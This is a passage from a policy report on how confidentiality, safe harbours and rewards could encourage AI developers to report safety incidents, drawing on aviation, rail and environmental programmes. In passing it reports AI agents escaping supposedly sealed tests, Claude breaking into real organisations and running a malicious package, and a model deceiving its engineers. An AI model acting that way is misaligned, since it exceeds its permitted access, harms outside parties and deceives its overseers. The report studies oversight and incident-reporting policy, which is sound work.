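The official had an interest in sounding calm, and nobody seems to have published a count that would show whether sharing fell. Even a proven drop would be hard to interpret, because the shutdown could also have disrupted sharing. Companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law, which it did retroactively in February 2026, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains.

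That renewal followed a second, very short lapse. The law now runs until 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035, but in early November the Senate had not begun to debate its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). If the law expires, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected. An AI law would need the same rule, since a lawsuit may be filed years after a report.

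Legal protection may well be necessary, but neither law brought in everyone it protected. Hospitals stayed out because joining meant duplicate work, and cybersecurity participants left a service whose output was often hard to use.

How much a company needs confidentiality probably depends on what it has to reveal. Sharing may have survived the lapse as well as it apparently did because most threat data concern attacks by someone else. But a hospital that explains its own mistake, or a developer that explains why its agents escaped, gives a plaintiff much of the case against it.

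### Confidentiality for AI companies

The June 2026 executive order covers confidentiality in much less detail than either law. Developers are to give the government access "subject to appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual property protection" and to requirements on use and nondisclosure (quoted in Ropes & Gray, 2026). The requirements on use matter most to a company that fears punishment, because they could stop testers from passing their findings to an enforcement agency. Whether they do depends on a framework that the White House has not published. An executive order also can't create a new privilege in court, and a later president can revoke it.

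The order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, now called GOLD EAGLE, relies on the 2015 cybersecurity law to protect the information companies share. Business associations told Congress in July that the whole programme would be at risk if that law expired, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Ropes & Gray advises companies to check that the law covers what they send, and warns that the information may later be subpoenaed. The law probably covers a newly found software flaw, but probably not an account of a model deceiving its engineers, unless the account also reveals a security weakness.

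Under California's SB 53, the state's Public Records Act does not cover reports of critical safety incidents, companies' assessments of the risks of using their models internally, or reports from employees. But the state's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports, may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The office must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The attorney general, who can seek fines under the law, may also pass reports on, and the law creates no privilege in court.

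A journalist can't get a report from the state, but an enforcement agency can. This access is unlikely to stop companies from filing reports, since the law makes them compulsory, but it gives companies a reason to include only what the law requires.

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. That reduces the risk that a rival will use a warning to copy a capability. The forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no figures or examples.

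The forum also warns that sharing loses its value quickly when companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It wants governments to ensure that joining a sharing scheme does not trigger a duty to report, since companies would then share less. This request is reasonable up to a point, but it comes from the companies that would have to report. If sharing an event also exempted a company from reporting it, companies could use the scheme to hide incidents. The patient safety law handles this better, because sending an analysis to a patient safety organisation neither creates nor removes a duty to report to the state.

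### Testing a model without exposing it

The surest way to keep information confidential is not to share it. CAISI has worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, on ways to evaluate models without exposing confidential data. A developer wants to protect its model weights. The government may want to protect its test questions, because they could contain classified information about weapons and because a developer that saw them could train its model to answer them.

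One technique for this uses a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer and the testers agree on a program that will run the test, and on exactly which results it may release.
2. They load the program into the enclave. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of it, and each side checks that this matches the program they agreed on.
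3. The developer sends in its model and the testers send in their questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can unlock them.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and scores the answers.
5. Only the agreed results come out, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly. The enclave then erases the rest.

The developer never sees the questions and the testers never get a copy of the model, but both still have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has found a flaw in the design. The method works best for fixed sets of questions. Skilled testers often read each answer before deciding what to try next, and they can't do that if the answers stay sealed.

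It also protects only the inputs to a test. If the model does alarmingly well on questions about nerve agents, CAISI will know, and the developer will again depend on legal limits on what CAISI may do with the finding.

HHS OIG recommends a related approach for hospitals, in which each would run the same query on its own records and send back only the totals. AI developers could do the same, for instance by counting how often their agents reached the open internet during tests that should have been sealed off from it. But outsiders would have to trust each developer to search its logs properly, and they couldn't learn from a total how the agents got out.

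### The case against secrecy

Confidentiality keeps information from people with a good claim to it. Patient advocates told HHS OIG that hospitals may be reporting errors to patient safety organisations just to keep the information from patients and their families. The inspectors didn't establish whether this happens, but the Kentucky ruling shows why hospitals might be tempted, because patients can't obtain a fact that appears only in a privileged analysis.

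The same could happen to the victims of an AI system. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them. Researchers need details to check a developer's explanation, and voters can't judge how well officials supervise the industry without learning what those officials knew. Secrecy can also protect the agency by hiding a warning that it ignored.

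The usual reply is that a programme can keep reports secret and publish the lessons, as NASA does. In one case, a hospital's patient safety organisation told it that a medical device was malfunctioning. The hospital found the device and fixed the problem without needing to know where it had first failed. From 2027, SB 53 similarly requires California's emergency services office to publish an annual summary of incidents with the companies' names removed.

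This works well for other developers, who mainly need to know what went wrong. It helps much less for a victim, who needs to know that the break-in happened and who was responsible, or for a customer choosing between two companies. A programme therefore needs a separate duty to tell victims that applies despite confidentiality, as the SAFE draft proposes. It could also protect a company's analysis without protecting the underlying facts. A court could then see an AI system's logs, as it can a medical record, but the engineers' candid account of why their safeguards failed would stay privileged.

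Publishing lessons also takes work that governments don't always do. Congress ordered the national database of medical errors in 2005, and its public website opened in 2019. An AI programme that took 14 years to publish anything would be useless, so the agreement with companies should include a deadline for publishing.

### When only a few companies could be the source

The United States has only six major developers, so a few details in a published account can reveal which one it came from, even if the account doesn't name it. If each detail rules out half the remaining companies, three details are enough to identify the source. Identifying one pilot among 500,000 would take about 19, so NASA can describe the weather, the aircraft and the radio call without revealing who the pilot was.

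An AI safety programme can hide the source of a report only by cutting details, but other developers often need those details to learn from the incident. Suppose the programme wanted to publish an anonymous account of one of Anthropic's break-ins. The useful details are the contractor's unexpected internet connection and the fictional target that shared its name with a real company. Anyone who knew which developers used that contractor could narrow the source to a few companies. Without those details, developers would learn only that they should check that their tests are sealed off from the internet, which they already knew.

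The programme could wait until several companies had reported similar failures, then describe them together. Google's models made nearly the same mistake as Anthropic's, so a joint account could have covered both without showing which company each detail came from. But other developers would have gone on running unsafe tests while the programme waited. Adding smaller developers to the group would not help hide the source of failures that only the most capable models can produce.

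Privilege is still useful when everyone knows which company is involved, as with the Hugging Face break-in. It could have kept OpenAI's analysis of the earlier warning signs out of American courts, though it would not have bound the European Commission. With that protection, OpenAI's engineers could have written the analysis for the government without a lawyer cutting the most useful paragraphs.

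## Safe harbours from penalties

Confidentiality limits who can read a company's report, but the agency that receives it could still punish the company. A safe harbour is a promise that those who report or cooperate under stated conditions will face a smaller penalty or none. Its value depends on who qualifies, which acts it excludes, the deadline for reporting, which penalties it removes and who settles disputes.

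### What the conditions look like

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) lets American railway workers report near misses to NASA, much as pilots do. In April 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, made the system's main protection a standing regulation in *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026).

Suppose a train driver breaks a speed limit and nobody gets hurt. If the violation is serious enough, the railway must normally revoke the certificate the driver needs to work. But it can't revoke the certificate if the driver reported the event in time and the reviewers accepted the report. The deadline is usually three days, excluding weekends and public holidays, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The railway also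 can't discipline the driver, and the regulator can't penalise the driver or, generally, the railway.

The 2026 rule offers no protection for events that involve:

- death, injury, illness or medical treatment;
- damage above the threshold for a reportable accident;
- an accident at a road crossing;
- a wilful violation, including banned use of alcohol or drugs;
- a substance abuse disorder;
- a leak of hazardous material;
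- sabotage or another crime;
- banned use of a personal phone or other device.

Railways already have to report many of these events to the regulator, so it has little reason to offer an amnesty in exchange for reports.

NASA screens each report before it goes to a peer review team, which has members from the railway, the regulator and usually a union. New York's transport authority asked the regulator to leave the decision to NASA alone. The regulator refused because the team may learn things NASA couldn't know, such as that a manager had watched the event or that the worker had been drinking and left that out of the report. The regulator says it is unusual for the team to reverse NASA's decision, but a worker filing a report still can't be completely sure of protection.

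The table compares the rail scheme with two safe harbours for companies, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy and the regulatory sandboxes in the EU AI Act.

| Condition | Rail scheme | Audit Policy | AI Act sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Workers who report and, usually, their railway | Companies that find and disclose their own violations | Companies that test an AI system under a plan agreed with a national authority |
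| Main exclusions | Injuries, major damage, crimes, wilful violations | Serious harm, repeat violations, breaches of existing orders | Departures from the plan, or bad faith |
| Deadline | Usually three working days | 21 days after discovery | None, because the parties agree terms in advance |
| What it removes | Discipline, loss of certificate, federal penalties | 75% or 100% of the punitive part of a fine | Administrative fines |
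| Who decides | NASA and the peer review team | The agency | The national authority |

None of the three stops an injured outsider from suing.

### Immunity for pilots and controllers

Aviation regulators have granted and withdrawn immunity several times, which gives some idea of how much it matters. On 1 January 1968 the FAA promised not to punish pilots, controllers or anyone else involved in a near mid-air collision who reported it. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) described this as a special one-year study, although the agency had encouraged voluntary reports since 1959. The FAA kept renewing the immunity until the end of 1971.

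The FAA ended its immunity programme because it had published its findings in 1969, later reports had confirmed them, and it saw no need to continue, according to its official chronology, quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (2007). It still wanted pilots to report near collisions but no longer offered them immunity, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972).

Finlayson and Ims concluded that few pilots had responded to the offer, yet the FAA was satisfied with the data. Both could be right, since a study of how near collisions happen doesn't need a report of every one. The episode is a poor test of how much immunity increases reporting, because the FAA began its study and its immunity on the same day, and publicity alone could have brought in more reports. But it shows how easily an agency can withdraw such a promise. The FAA had offered immunity in exchange for data and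 ended it once it had enough. When it offered pilots another waiver in 1975, they had good reason to wonder how long it would last.

The change in Denmark was much larger. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to slides by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). Parliament voted unanimously to change the law in 2001.

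SKYbrary's aviation safety article *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes the new system. Pilots and controllers must report incidents, but they have immunity if they do so within 72 hours, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. Anyone who breaks the confidentiality of a report commits an offence. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, its head of incident investigation.

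Reports rose 65-fold, but the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone. The same law made reporting compulsory rather than voluntary for Danish controllers, and it restored the confidentiality whose loss had halved reporting in the 1990s. Any of these changes could have produced many more reports.

A Dutch case shows the effect of fear of punishment more clearly, because the law stayed the same. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when the pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but imposed no punishment. Moxon reported for FlightGlobal that controllers' incident reports still fell by half. If AI developers react similarly, formal EU proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could discourage reports even without a fine.

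### Airline programmes that lapsed

In the 1990s, American airlines began running their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. A committee with members from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews each report. Pilots who admit mistakes can avoid company discipline as well as FAA penalties, except in cases of apparent crime, substance abuse or deliberate falsification. By the end of 2008 there were nearly 170 of these programmes at more than 70 operators, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009).

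The airline, the union and the FAA all had to agree to renew each programme every two years. Delta's pilots left theirs in 2006. Late in 2008 the pilots' programmes at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed. In every case the airline and the union disagreed about when the airline could punish a pilot who had admitted a mistake, though both sides said they supported the programme.

Delta and its pilots agreed in January 2009 to revive their Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), after more than two years without it. The FAA publicly urged US Airways and American to revive theirs too, according to ISHN's *Delta rejoins Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). American did so that March, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009).

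There is no count of the reports these four airlines lost. The Flight Safety Foundation and other supporters of voluntary programmes estimated that about 98% of the programmes' information would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties, but that figure is a guess.

Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, thought the problems probably wouldn't have arisen without the renewal rule. Rory Kay of the pilots' union wanted to keep some form of renewal, because these programmes depend on trust and new people have to rebuild it. Kay's argument has some merit, but the rule also let either side shut down a safety programme during a labour dispute.

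The FAA had kept its promises throughout, but the programmes failed because the pilots also feared their employers. An AI safe harbour could have the same gap. A government can promise not to fine a developer that reports a break-out, but the engineer who found it may worry more that a manager will blame them.

### The freight railways' promise

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and burning chemicals forced people to leave their homes. The following month the largest freight railways, known as Class I railroads, all promised to join C3RS. Their trade association said in a letter quoted in Railway Age's *AAR* that it hoped to work with the regulator and employees on "an even better system".

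None of them belonged at the time, and in 2022 the scheme's members employed only 23% of eligible workers. GAO asked 14 railways outside the scheme why they stayed out:

| Reason | Railways that gave it |
|---|---|
| They already had similar internal systems | 10 |
| They objected to the protection from discipline | 6 |
| Information would arrive too slowly | 5 |
| They had doubts about confidentiality | 5 |

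The delay that people complain about is there to protect workers. NASA waits at least 30 days before it passes on a report, so that the railway can't easily work out who sent it. A railway can act on a report to its own hotline the same day.

Discipline became the main point of public dispute. The railways feared that workers would report violations managers already knew about to escape punishment. They wanted to be able to discipline people who repeatedly reported the same violation, and said aviation allowed this for a second report within five years. The aviation rule is narrower, at least for reports to NASA, because it counts violations the FAA has found, not those a pilot has reported.

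Unions replied that workers wouldn't use a hotline that could get them punished. Funk (2024) notes in *Norfolk Southern is first big U.S. freight railway to let workers use* that railways have a long history of firing people who report injuries or safety violations. If that history makes workers afraid of internal hotlines, the railways' most common reason for staying out is weak.

Norfolk Southern started a pilot of confidential close-call reporting in early 2024 for about 1,000 drivers and conductors in three places. That April, BNSF agreed to a pilot for about 650 dispatchers, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *USDOT and FRA Secure Additional Class I Participation in Confidential Close Call* (2024). A working group of railways, unions and officials tried to reach a broader agreement, but the regulator disbanded it in March 2025, telling members that it had "reached an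 impasse", according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*.

As of 24 August 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 members, mostly passenger lines and small freight companies. The agency had counted 27 in January 2024, but the decline may be smaller than it looks because the agency used to count one holding company as six railroads. Norfolk Southern's pilot was the only entry from a Class I railroad, and BNSF was not listed.

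Jared Cassity, safety director of a rail union, accuses the railways of taking back their promise and the regulator of preparing a weaker scheme that would allow excessive discipline (Cassity 2026, *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*). The April rule does not support all of this, since it bars railways from revoking the certificates of workers whose reports qualify. But it lets a railway and the regulator sign an agreement without a union, which all four labour organisations that commented opposed. The regulator's reason for allowing this was that some railway workers have no union.

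### Whether the rail scheme improved safety

The best evidence comes from four pilots that began between 2007 and 2010. In *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) found that derailments fell by 20% to 41% at three of them, and considered the fall statistically significant at two.

At the fourth site, derailments fell by 32%, but they fell by 40% in a comparison area without C3RS, so the evaluators did not attribute the site's decline to C3RS. That larger fall also makes the other sites' results less impressive, because it shows how far derailments could fall without C3RS.

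The evidence is stronger at one site, where derailments fell by 30% while workers were using the scheme heavily. When they stopped reporting a common error, driving over a wrongly set switch, derailments from that cause returned to about their earlier rate. This reversal makes the gain harder to attribute to a general trend, although something else may have changed at the same time.

Another site held 39% fewer disciplinary hearings, saving an estimated $890,000. The drop benefits the railway but is weak evidence of improved safety, since a scheme that bars discipline should reduce hearings even if workers make just as many mistakes.

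The fourth site also had the most reports, over three times as many per worker as any other. Ranney and colleagues describe a "get out of jail free" attitude there, with workers seeking protection but giving too little detail for anyone to fix the problem. This supports the railways' objection, but management had contributed to that attitude. Workers distrusted a stricter discipline system, and one who had reported an event lost six months of work over a related offence. A government that judges an AI programme by how many reports it receives could likewise mistake a high number for success.

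Later comparisons are less convincing. CBS News cites an analysis by the regulator in which accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at member railways and 3% elsewhere. But Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* that members did better only in some cases and not consistently over time. They also couldn't separate the effects of C3RS from other safety measures. Nearly all members are passenger lines or smaller freight companies, which may differ from the largest freight railways in many other ways.

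The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) looked at a trial at one large freight railway, where workers doubted that the railway would keep its promises and often filed reports that lacked detail. The trial was originally due to last 12 months, and the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. Workers learn to trust a safe harbour by seeing that colleagues who use it go unpunished, which takes time. So if an AI programme ran for one year and attracted few reports, that would not prove that safe harbours fail.

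### The Audit Policy

The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy is a closer model for AI because it protects companies. The agency adopted it in 1995 and revised it in 2000. A pollution fine normally combines repayment of what the company gained by breaking the law with a punitive amount based on how serious the violation was. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions doesn't pay the punitive amount. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, it pays a quarter of that amount. The agency generally doesn't recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify.

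The agency can still take back what the company gained by breaking the law. Otherwise, a factory that saved $5 million by not installing a filter could confess, keep the money and end up better off than a competitor that had installed one.

The company must find the violation voluntarily, disclose it within 21 days and normally correct it within 60 days. It must also come forward before the government or a plaintiff would probably have found the violation. The 21 days start when anyone at the company has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't gain time by delaying the investigation. Arnold and Llerena complained that under state AI laws, the duty to report often begins only after an investigation has established what happened.

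*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if they had recently experienced inspections or other enforcement. Companies apparently valued the reduced penalties more when they had been reminded that they might be caught. Immunity from prosecution for disclosed violations also made disclosure more likely.

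*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations then improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these companies less afterwards, which could make their compliance look better than it was, because fewer inspections find fewer violations. The improvement in environmental performance is therefore stronger evidence that they behaved better. But companies that chose to disclose may already have been planning to clean up.

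In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found that companies with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promises to police themselves. Companies were more likely to keep these promises under close surveillance, but also when they had made them without an explicit threat. An AI safe harbour might therefore work best for developers that were already fairly careful, while careless ones would still need inspections.

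### Safe harbours for AI developers

The break-outs of July 2026 show how the Audit Policy's conditions might work for AI. Anthropic would have a good case, because it found its incidents itself. OpenAI's case over the Hugging Face attack would be weaker, because Hugging Face had already announced it. OpenAI would also struggle to qualify over the German wiki, because OpenAI said nothing about that incident for weeks.

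Even Anthropic could fail the test of serious harm, because Claude's malicious package ran on 15 real systems. If officials could decide afterwards that this was serious, a company in Anthropic's position would have to report without knowing whether it was protected. An AI safe harbour could reduce this uncertainty by defining serious harm in advance, perhaps based on the number of people affected or the cost of repairs.

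The EU AI Act has a safe harbour for testing, but not for reporting incidents. Article 57 provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can develop and test an AI system for a limited time under a national authority's supervision. If the company keeps to an agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaking the Act. Other regulators that helped supervise the test will not fine it under the laws they enforce either. The company remains liable for any damage its experiments do to third parties.

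This protection would be useful to a company that wanted to try something risky without guessing how officials would later interpret the law. It might be less useful in a break-out. If the plan called for a sealed test environment but a contractor accidentally left an internet connection open, as happened with Anthropic, the company would have acted in good faith but not kept to the plan. Its lawyers and the authority could easily disagree about whether it was protected. It is also unclear whether a national authority's promise would bind the European Commission, which fines the makers of general-purpose models.

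Texas offers broader protection. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This gives companies one less reason to avoid looking for problems. But they don't have to tell the government what they found to use the defence, so they may test more without reporting more.

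Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would protect developers from civil liability for errors in AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical details of its model and update them within 30 days of discovering a significant new way in which the model fails. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The bill takes the opposite approach to the AI Act, since it would remove the compensation that European law leaves in place.

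### Protecting outside researchers

Some proposals would protect people who investigate AI companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help make a weapon may have to break the company's rules, and the company could close the researcher's account or sue.

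They ask companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would keep researchers' accounts open. Companies could, for instance, let universities or another independent body vet researchers, or offer a fair appeal against suspension. Researchers would still have to obey the law and respect users' privacy.

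In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks. It thought researchers' difficulties came mostly from sources other than that law, such as the companies' own terms. That left the companies with much of the power to solve the problem. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes that protect researchers, and a centre that would send each report to every developer it might affect.

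Protecting researchers could also make companies more willing to report. If more outsiders are looking for flaws, a company has less chance of keeping one secret and more to gain from disclosing it first. But researchers can usually test only models they can already access, so they wouldn't have found Anthropic's break-ins, which happened in private tests.

### Whether immunity rewards carelessness

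The main argument against safe harbours is that people take less care when they can escape punishment by confessing. Immunity is also hard to justify to the victims. If an AI agent destroys a hospital's records, the patients will think it unfair that the developer avoided a fine by reporting the incident within three days.

Vince Verna of the train drivers' union rejected the railways' description of C3RS as a "get-out-of-jail-free" programme. He called it "a don't-shoot-the-messenger program" in a story by the University of Maryland's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, which CBS News carried. Verna's description fits a worker who reports a faulty signal, but it fits an AI developer less well, because the developer has usually caused the problem it reports.

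Supporters of safe harbours answer that exclusions deny protection to the worst conduct. Exclusions work reasonably well for drunk train drivers, but carelessness by a company is harder to identify. A developer may have skipped a test because it seemed unnecessary or because the launch was late, and its own report may be the only evidence of the reason. A strict exclusion for negligence could therefore discourage the reports that would reveal negligence.

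A deadline prevents a company from waiting to see whether anybody finds out. A 72-hour limit would have disqualified OpenAI's disclosure of the wiki incident. But a short deadline may lead companies to report before they understand what happened, so they should be able to send a brief notice first and the analysis later.

A government can best answer victims' objections by waiving the fine but leaving the company liable for compensation. Careless companies then still pay for the damage they cause, and the state gives up only its own claim. Reducing the penalty for companies that report themselves, as Kaplow and Shavell propose, also preserves some deterrence where there is no victim to compensate.

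But companies can still stay silent to avoid compensating victims. Suppose an AI system causes $20 million of damage, the fine would be $50 million, and there is a 10% chance that anyone discovers who was responsible. These figures are invented and leave out harm to the company's reputation. A company that stays silent expects to lose 10% of $70 million, or $7 million. If it reports the incident, it pays no fine but has to pay the victims $20 million.

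For reporting to cost a company no more than hiding the damage, the government would have to raise the chance of discovery to about 29%, or raise the fine for companies it catches hiding such damage to $180 million. Cutting the compensation to $7 million would also work, but the victims would then bear most of the cost. The government could pay the remaining $13 million, but taxpayers would then be covering damage that an AI company had caused.

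## Rewards, pressure and the threat of law

Confidentiality and safe harbours can only reduce what a company loses by reporting. In the earlier near-miss example, a company with complete confidentiality and immunity would still save $600,000 by staying silent, so it would report only if it got something worth more than that in return.

A government could offer useful findings, lighter supervision, public praise or a better chance of winning government contracts. It could also make staying out less attractive, chiefly by threatening compulsory rules. Economists have studied several of these motives in an American programme to cut toxic pollution.

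### Who joined the 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies that refused to join, or joined and missed their targets, faced no penalty. Members got some technical help, a certificate and a mention in the agency's reports.

EPA (1999) counted 10,167 eligible companies. It invited about 7,500 of them, and 1,294 joined the programme, which is 13% of those eligible or 17% of those invited. But the agency had tried hardest to recruit the biggest polluters, and 64% of them joined. Despite the low take-up, members therefore accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases.

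Members set their own goals, so some participated more deeply than others. The EPA could not calculate how large a reduction 515 members had promised. Of the other 779 members, 593 met or beat their pledges and 186 fell short.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that public recognition and the chance to avoid liabilities and the cost of complying with compulsory rules gave chemical companies strong incentives to join the programme.

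*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008), a later study of 325 manufacturers, put more weight on trouble with regulators. It found that 42% of members had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10% of non-members. Members were also much larger, and larger companies attract more attention from inspectors. After adjusting for size and other differences, the study estimated that a recent enforcement action raised the chance of joining by 12 percentage points.

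Companies were also more likely to join if they operated in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Innes and Sam interpret this as an attempt to head off stricter regulation, since campaigners in those states had a better chance of getting it.

The two studies disagree about whether customers influence a company's decision to join. Innes and Sam found no sign that companies selling directly to consumers were more likely to join. They also point out that even a researcher had to work to get the members' names, so shoppers could hardly have rewarded those companies for joining. Public recognition may work better in AI, where newspapers report which companies sign.

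The evidence on liability is also mixed. State laws that made polluters liable without proof of negligence had no clear effect on whether companies joined. But companies were more likely to join if the government had linked them to more sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. A company that already expects to pay for a cleanup may worry more about its relations with officials than one that is only subject to a strict law.

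### The reward EPA said it did not offer

EPA told companies the programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning members would get no relief from normal enforcement. Yet Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 membership had cut inspections of a company's factories by 26% to 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%. These estimates allow for differences in how much the factories polluted.

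Inspectors may have sensibly turned their attention to companies that had made no promises. Companies with the most to gain from fewer inspections were the most likely to join, so they may have expected to be inspected less if they joined, despite the official denial.

EPA later offered such rewards openly through its National Environmental Performance Track, which let members report less often and gave them more flexible air permits. Open rewards are better for AI too. A developer can't hold officials to a favour they never promised, and its rivals can't tell whether it received one. The White House has already clashed with one developer, so unwritten favours would also make companies suspect that officials were rewarding political loyalty.

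### Whether 33/50 reduced pollution

Members cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, while other companies cut theirs by 40%. But EPA did not invite companies to join until 1991. Its own figures show that the companies that later joined had cut releases by 20% by 1990, compared with 7% for the rest. About a third of the members' total reduction therefore came before the programme existed.

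The largest reductions were in chemicals that the United States was phasing out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Releases of the other chemicals still fell by half.

Economists have tried to separate the programme's effect from these trends, with conflicting results:

- Khanna and Damon put the reduction due to membership at under 19%, according to Innes and Sam.
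- Innes and Sam's own estimate was over 45% of members' 1990 emissions, with most of the effect in the first year.
- A 2007 study by Vidovic and Khanna, which Innes and Sam also describe, found that the effect vanished after accounting for changes over time.
- *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) reported that members cut releases significantly faster than non-members, but that the difference was smaller when measured with company-level participation data.

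Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined a voluntary EPA programme. Some factories had also made their own commitment to the EPA, but this was not associated with lower emissions. Vidovic and Khanna conclude that voluntary programmes without rewards or penalties are unlikely to work.

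Their comparison could miss a real effect, because a company that had pledged to cut pollution might have done so at any of its factories. A threat of regulation can also hide the effect of joining. If it frightens the whole industry into polluting less, members and non-members will both improve.

Still, the doubts are serious enough that a government shouldn't judge an AI programme by what its members do after joining, because companies tend to sign up for things they were going to do anyway. The signatories of the September accord, for example, were already taking some of its steps.

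### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI openly offers lighter supervision to companies that sign it. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and find another way to show that it complies.

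The Commission promises companies that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty. It says it will focus enforcement on whether they keep to the code's terms, and that they will benefit from "increased trust" (European Commission's *General FAQ*). According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), other companies must report the measures they have taken to comply and may get more requests for information, while following the code may count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* warns that companies that don't follow the code may also face more demands for access to their models.

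In the earlier example, a 2% chance of a $600 million fine had an expected cost of $12 million. If signing the code persuaded the Commission to cut the fine by a quarter, a figure invented for illustration, the expected saving would be $3 million. The company would have to discount that saving heavily, because the Commission has said only that it may take the code into account.

Signatories also get a say in how the code works in practice. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are among the developers in a task force, led by the AI Office, that coordinates guidance and technical work. It first met in January 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*.

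The first 26 signatories of the EU's AI code of practice included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI (Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025)). The list later grew to 28, but the latest version, on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has only 21 full signatories. Eight little-known companies, including Lawise and Humane Technology, are no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, has been added. The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals. The list includes no Chinese developers.

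Of the six major American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in full, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta refused. Mondaq's *AI Act* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. The Commission was offering legal certainty as the main reason to sign, so Meta was rejecting that promise, not just asking for a larger reward.

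xAI accepted the safety and security chapter but complained that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules overreached (The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). It has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. If the Commission had offered only the whole code, xAI might have signed none of it. A government that mainly wants safety information may therefore get more members by keeping that request separate from disputes over copyright. This would not necessarily have won over Meta, which could also have signed the safety chapter alone.

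### How the AI Office treated signatories

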